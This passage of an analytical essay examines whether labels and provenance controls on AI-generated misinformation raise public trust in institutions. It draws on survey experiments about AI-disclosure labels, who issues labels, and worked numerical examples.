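The effect of false belief on trust, a, matters most because the evidence leaves it uncertain. In the experiment with 1,670 Americans, mock social media posts containing misinformation raised false belief without lowering trust, which suggests that a is close to zero for some content. In the Slovak panel, the estimate of a from the older statistical model was about 0.2 for trust in experts, but that model tends to overstate effects. The size of the reverse effect, b, hardly matters, because the feedback between the two is tiny when a is small.

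Better technology can help only to a limited extent, since stopping all of AI's false content would only double the gain in the example. If platforms instead labelled a third of AI falsehoods, and half of the viewers who would otherwise have believed them accepted the label, the controls would neutralise about 17% of AI's false content and trust would rise by 0.004 SD. Even if AI made half of the false content, controls stopped all of it and a were 0.3, trust would rise by about 0.16 SD.

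The calculation also assumes that nothing replaces the AI-made falsehoods that disappear. People who want stories about corrupt ministers may read ones written by humans instead. If human-made falsehoods replaced half of the AI-made ones that disappeared, the gain would halve again.

On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the general doubt that fakes create in people who don't believe them. Suppose that knowing about AI fakes lowers trust in news organisations by 0.05 SD, about the loss for each source in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* trial, and that controls undo half of it. Trust then rises by a further 0.026 SD, twice the 0.013 SD gain in the original example. But labels could also remind people of fakes. If this lowered trust by 0.026 SD instead, it would cancel the original gain and leave trust 0.013 SD lower than before the controls. Trials can test whether labels are more likely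 to reduce doubt or increase it.

### What happens when people see a label

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the strongest sample, 3,861 British adults whom a polling company recruited from randomly drawn addresses. In mid-2024, they saw an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC web page. About half also saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article.

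The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, although the text was the same. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not measurably change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation in online news. The result on general concern is some reassurance that labels do not spread doubt in the way that Tulin and colleagues' video about fake political news did. But one line under one article is a much weaker reminder than a feed in which every fifth post has a label, so the effect of widespread labeling could be different.

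Part of the accuracy penalty came from unfamiliarity. A random half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that the label lowered the article's accuracy rating by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and by about 0.08 points among those who had. Of those who had read it, 53% said they had recently heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. The penalty may therefore have shrunk since 2024 as AI has become more familiar.

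#### When newsrooms disclose

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust in news. Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or they could just not use it?*, gave 1,483 Americans one of three news stories generated by an AI company, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Some versions had a label disclosing the use of AI. On average, people found the labelled stories less trustworthy, though no less accurate or fair. Most of the drop in trust came from people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work. This conflicts with the hope that disclosure will mainly reassure the public.

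Prajod and her co-authors asked 40 people to read news articles from a fictional outlet with no AI disclosure, a single line about AI, or a detailed statement. The detailed statement described which steps involved AI, mentioned that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Compared with no disclosure, the detailed statement lowered trust scores and the share of people willing to subscribe, while the single line left both about the same. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

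With 40 people, the study could have missed a small loss of trust from the single-line disclosure. The fictional outlet also had no reputation, so the results may not apply to a newspaper that readers have known for years. Both kinds of disclosure led more people to check an article's sources. That can be good even when trust falls, because readers who check sources depend less on trust.

The penalty may apply to other institutions too. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. If Jana's health ministry labels an AI image in a vaccine leaflet, she may trust the ministry less than if it had left the image unlabelled. This gives institutions an incentive to hide their use of AI, and a legal duty to disclose it can reduce that incentive only if someone enforces the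 duty.

#### Labels for harm and labels for origin

Some labels warn that content could mislead, while others only describe how it was made. According to LeeYouk's summary of work by Wittenberg and colleagues, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, but warnings about harm, alone or combined with AI-origin labels, did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation.

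A warning about harm is harder to issue than a mark of origin, because someone must first decide that a post is misleading, whereas a company can detect a watermark automatically. This helps to explain why the new laws mostly require marks of origin, even though those marks don't show whether content is accurate. Warnings can also spread doubt. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Hameleers and van der Meer in which warnings about misinformation lowered people's trust in unrelated information as well.

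#### What people infer from a missing label

When some fakes are labelled, people may assume that unlabelled content is genuine. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

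This confidence can be misplaced. Suppose 10% of the political videos in Jana's feed are deepfakes, and her platform labels a third of the deepfakes and never labels a genuine video. Of 1,000 videos, 900 are genuine and 100 are deepfakes, of which about 67 have no label. The chance that an unlabelled video is a deepfake is 67 ÷ 967, or about 7%. If Jana thinks the platform catches 95% of deepfakes, she will put the chance at 5 ÷ 905, or about 0.6%. The missing label should have reduced her suspicion only from 10% to 7%, so she trusts unlabelled deepfakes far more than she should.

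Labelling more AI-generated content makes an unlabelled video more likely to be genuine, but it also makes people rely on labels more. A falsehood that someone wrote or filmed without AI would have no label even if all AI-generated content were labelled.

#### Trust in the item and trust in the institution

Very little of this evidence concerns trust in institutions. Wang and colleagues measured how accurate people thought an article was, their interest in and support for a policy, and their concern about misinformation. Toff and Simon's main finding is about how trustworthy people found a news story. Prajod and colleagues asked about the outlet as well as the article, but the outlet was fictional. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in whoever disclosed using AI, which is closer to institutional trust. But they asked whether disclosure harms the person or organisation that makes it, not whether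 labels across a whole feed help everyone else.

None of these trials measured whether labels on AI content make people trust governments, courts or scientific agencies more. Officials who say that labels protect trust are therefore relying on a partly tested argument, and the tests have mostly measured how credible people find individual items.

### Who issues the label

A label is a claim, so people judge it, like a denial, partly by who makes it. If the health ministry labels a deepfake of its minister as fake, Jana learns nothing, because she thinks the ministry would say the same about a genuine recording. She might believe the same label from her family doctor.

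In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. Some saw how Ground News, a company that tracks political bias in the media, classified each headline. Others saw ChatGPT's assessment of whether the headline was accurate, and a control group saw neither.

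Ground News ratings raised the perceived accuracy of headlines most on average, but people largely discounted the ratings when a headline's politics did not match their own. The ratings also had less effect on conservatives than on liberals and moderates. ChatGPT's assessments worked about equally well across political groups. People rated headlines as more accurate when ChatGPT called them accurate and less accurate when it called them inaccurate.

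This fits the idea that people more readily accept a judgement from a source that seems neutral. But the comparison is imperfect because Ground News described political leaning, while ChatGPT judged accuracy and gave an explanation. The experiment also measured only perceived accuracy and willingness to share, so it can't show whether trust in the news media, Ground News or ChatGPT increased. If people across the political spectrum follow ChatGPT's ratings, its mistakes will mislead people on all sides.

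The choice of labeller involves different trade-offs for each group that might do it.

**Officials** can act quickly and have legal powers, but their labels carry least weight with people who distrust the government, who are also the most likely to believe falsehoods about it. Officials can also order posts removed, but India's three-hour deadline gives platforms little time to check whether an order is justified, and users cannot judge a post that has disappeared. Removing true criticism might even raise trust that the government does not deserve, since Guriev and colleagues found that mobile internet lowered approval of governments only where they did not censor it.

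Platforms can automatically label the origin of millions of posts without deciding whether each one is true. But they apply labels inconsistently, and users often can't tell whether a label came from a hidden mark, a detection tool or the person who posted the content. A user who has seen obvious AI videos without labels has reason to doubt the system.

**Experts**, such as fact-checkers and scientists, can judge accuracy, which automatic marks cannot. But experts are slower, and some people see them as partisan. In Berlinski and colleagues' experiment, corrections from news organisations barely helped the Republicans whom the fraud tweets had affected.

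Ordinary users can also write labels. On X, users can add a note to a post, and the note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. This should reduce the suspicion that one side controls the labels, which was the weakness of the Ground News ratings. But the rule may also keep notes off the most divisive claims, or delay them until most readers have seen the post. None of the trials above tested labels written by users.

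With provenance records, Jana can check a signature instead of relying on a platform's judgement, but she still has to trust whoever signed. Even if a valid record proves that a video came from the ministry, she has no reason to believe the video if she thinks the ministry lies. A missing signature doesn't help her judge a supposed leak either, because nobody would expect the ministry to sign a genuine one.

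A label that says only "false" relies entirely on its issuer's reputation. A label could avoid some of this dependence by linking to something people can check for themselves, such as the original, unaltered photograph, which gives even a distrustful reader a reason to reconsider. In Toff and Simon's experiment, listing the sources behind an AI-written story largely cancelled the loss of trust. Costello and colleagues' chatbot changed believers' minds by answering their specific arguments.

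### Reasons for controls that do not depend on trust rising

A control can be worth having even if it doesn't raise trust ratings. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* mentions reducing "the risk of deception and manipulation", which is a separate goal from restoring trust. A father who sends his savings to a criminal imitating his daughter's voice loses the money whether or not he trusts his government. California's legislature included fraud and extortion among its reasons for the provenance law.

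The case for controls is clearest for sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban is justified because it protects the people in the pictures, whether or not it changes what viewers believe about institutions.

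Controls can also protect people who still trust institutions. If half of the evacuation notices bearing a ministry's logo were forged, people who trust the ministry would be in the most danger, because they would follow a forged notice into a flooded valley. Signed notices would let them identify the real ones. Distrustful people would gain less, because proof that a notice is genuine doesn't persuade someone who doubts the ministry. This is a reason to sign official messages now, while many people would still act on them.

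Controls may do more to prevent losses of trust than to reverse them. In the earlier example, AI made 25 of every 100 false items that matter. Suppose that without controls AI's output triples to 75 items while the other 75 stay the same. The total rises to 150, which directly raises false belief by 0.5 SD, and trust falls by about 0.052 SD. If controls stop half of AI's output, the total rises only to 112.5, and trust falls by about 0.013 SD. The controls prevent a loss of 0.039 SD, three times the gain in the original example, but polls would show only that trust fell after the controls took effect.

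Prevention matters even more if trust doesn't recover when false beliefs fade. In that case, removing a false story after people have believed it might do nothing for trust, while stopping it beforehand would prevent the whole loss. This argument holds only if false stories lower trust and AI adds to the total supply of them. If AI only replaced stories that people would have written anyway, leaving AI uncontrolled wouldn't lower trust much.

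Provenance can also protect true accusations, and so lower trust that an institution does not deserve. If a phone signs a recording as it is made, a minister who rigged a contract will find it harder to dismiss the recording as a deepfake. In the earlier example, the risk of forgery cut the confidence that such a recording justified from 92% to 24%. A reliable record of the original capture would restore much of that lost confidence. Trust in the minister would fall, which would look like a failure of the controls in a survey, although voters would be better informed.
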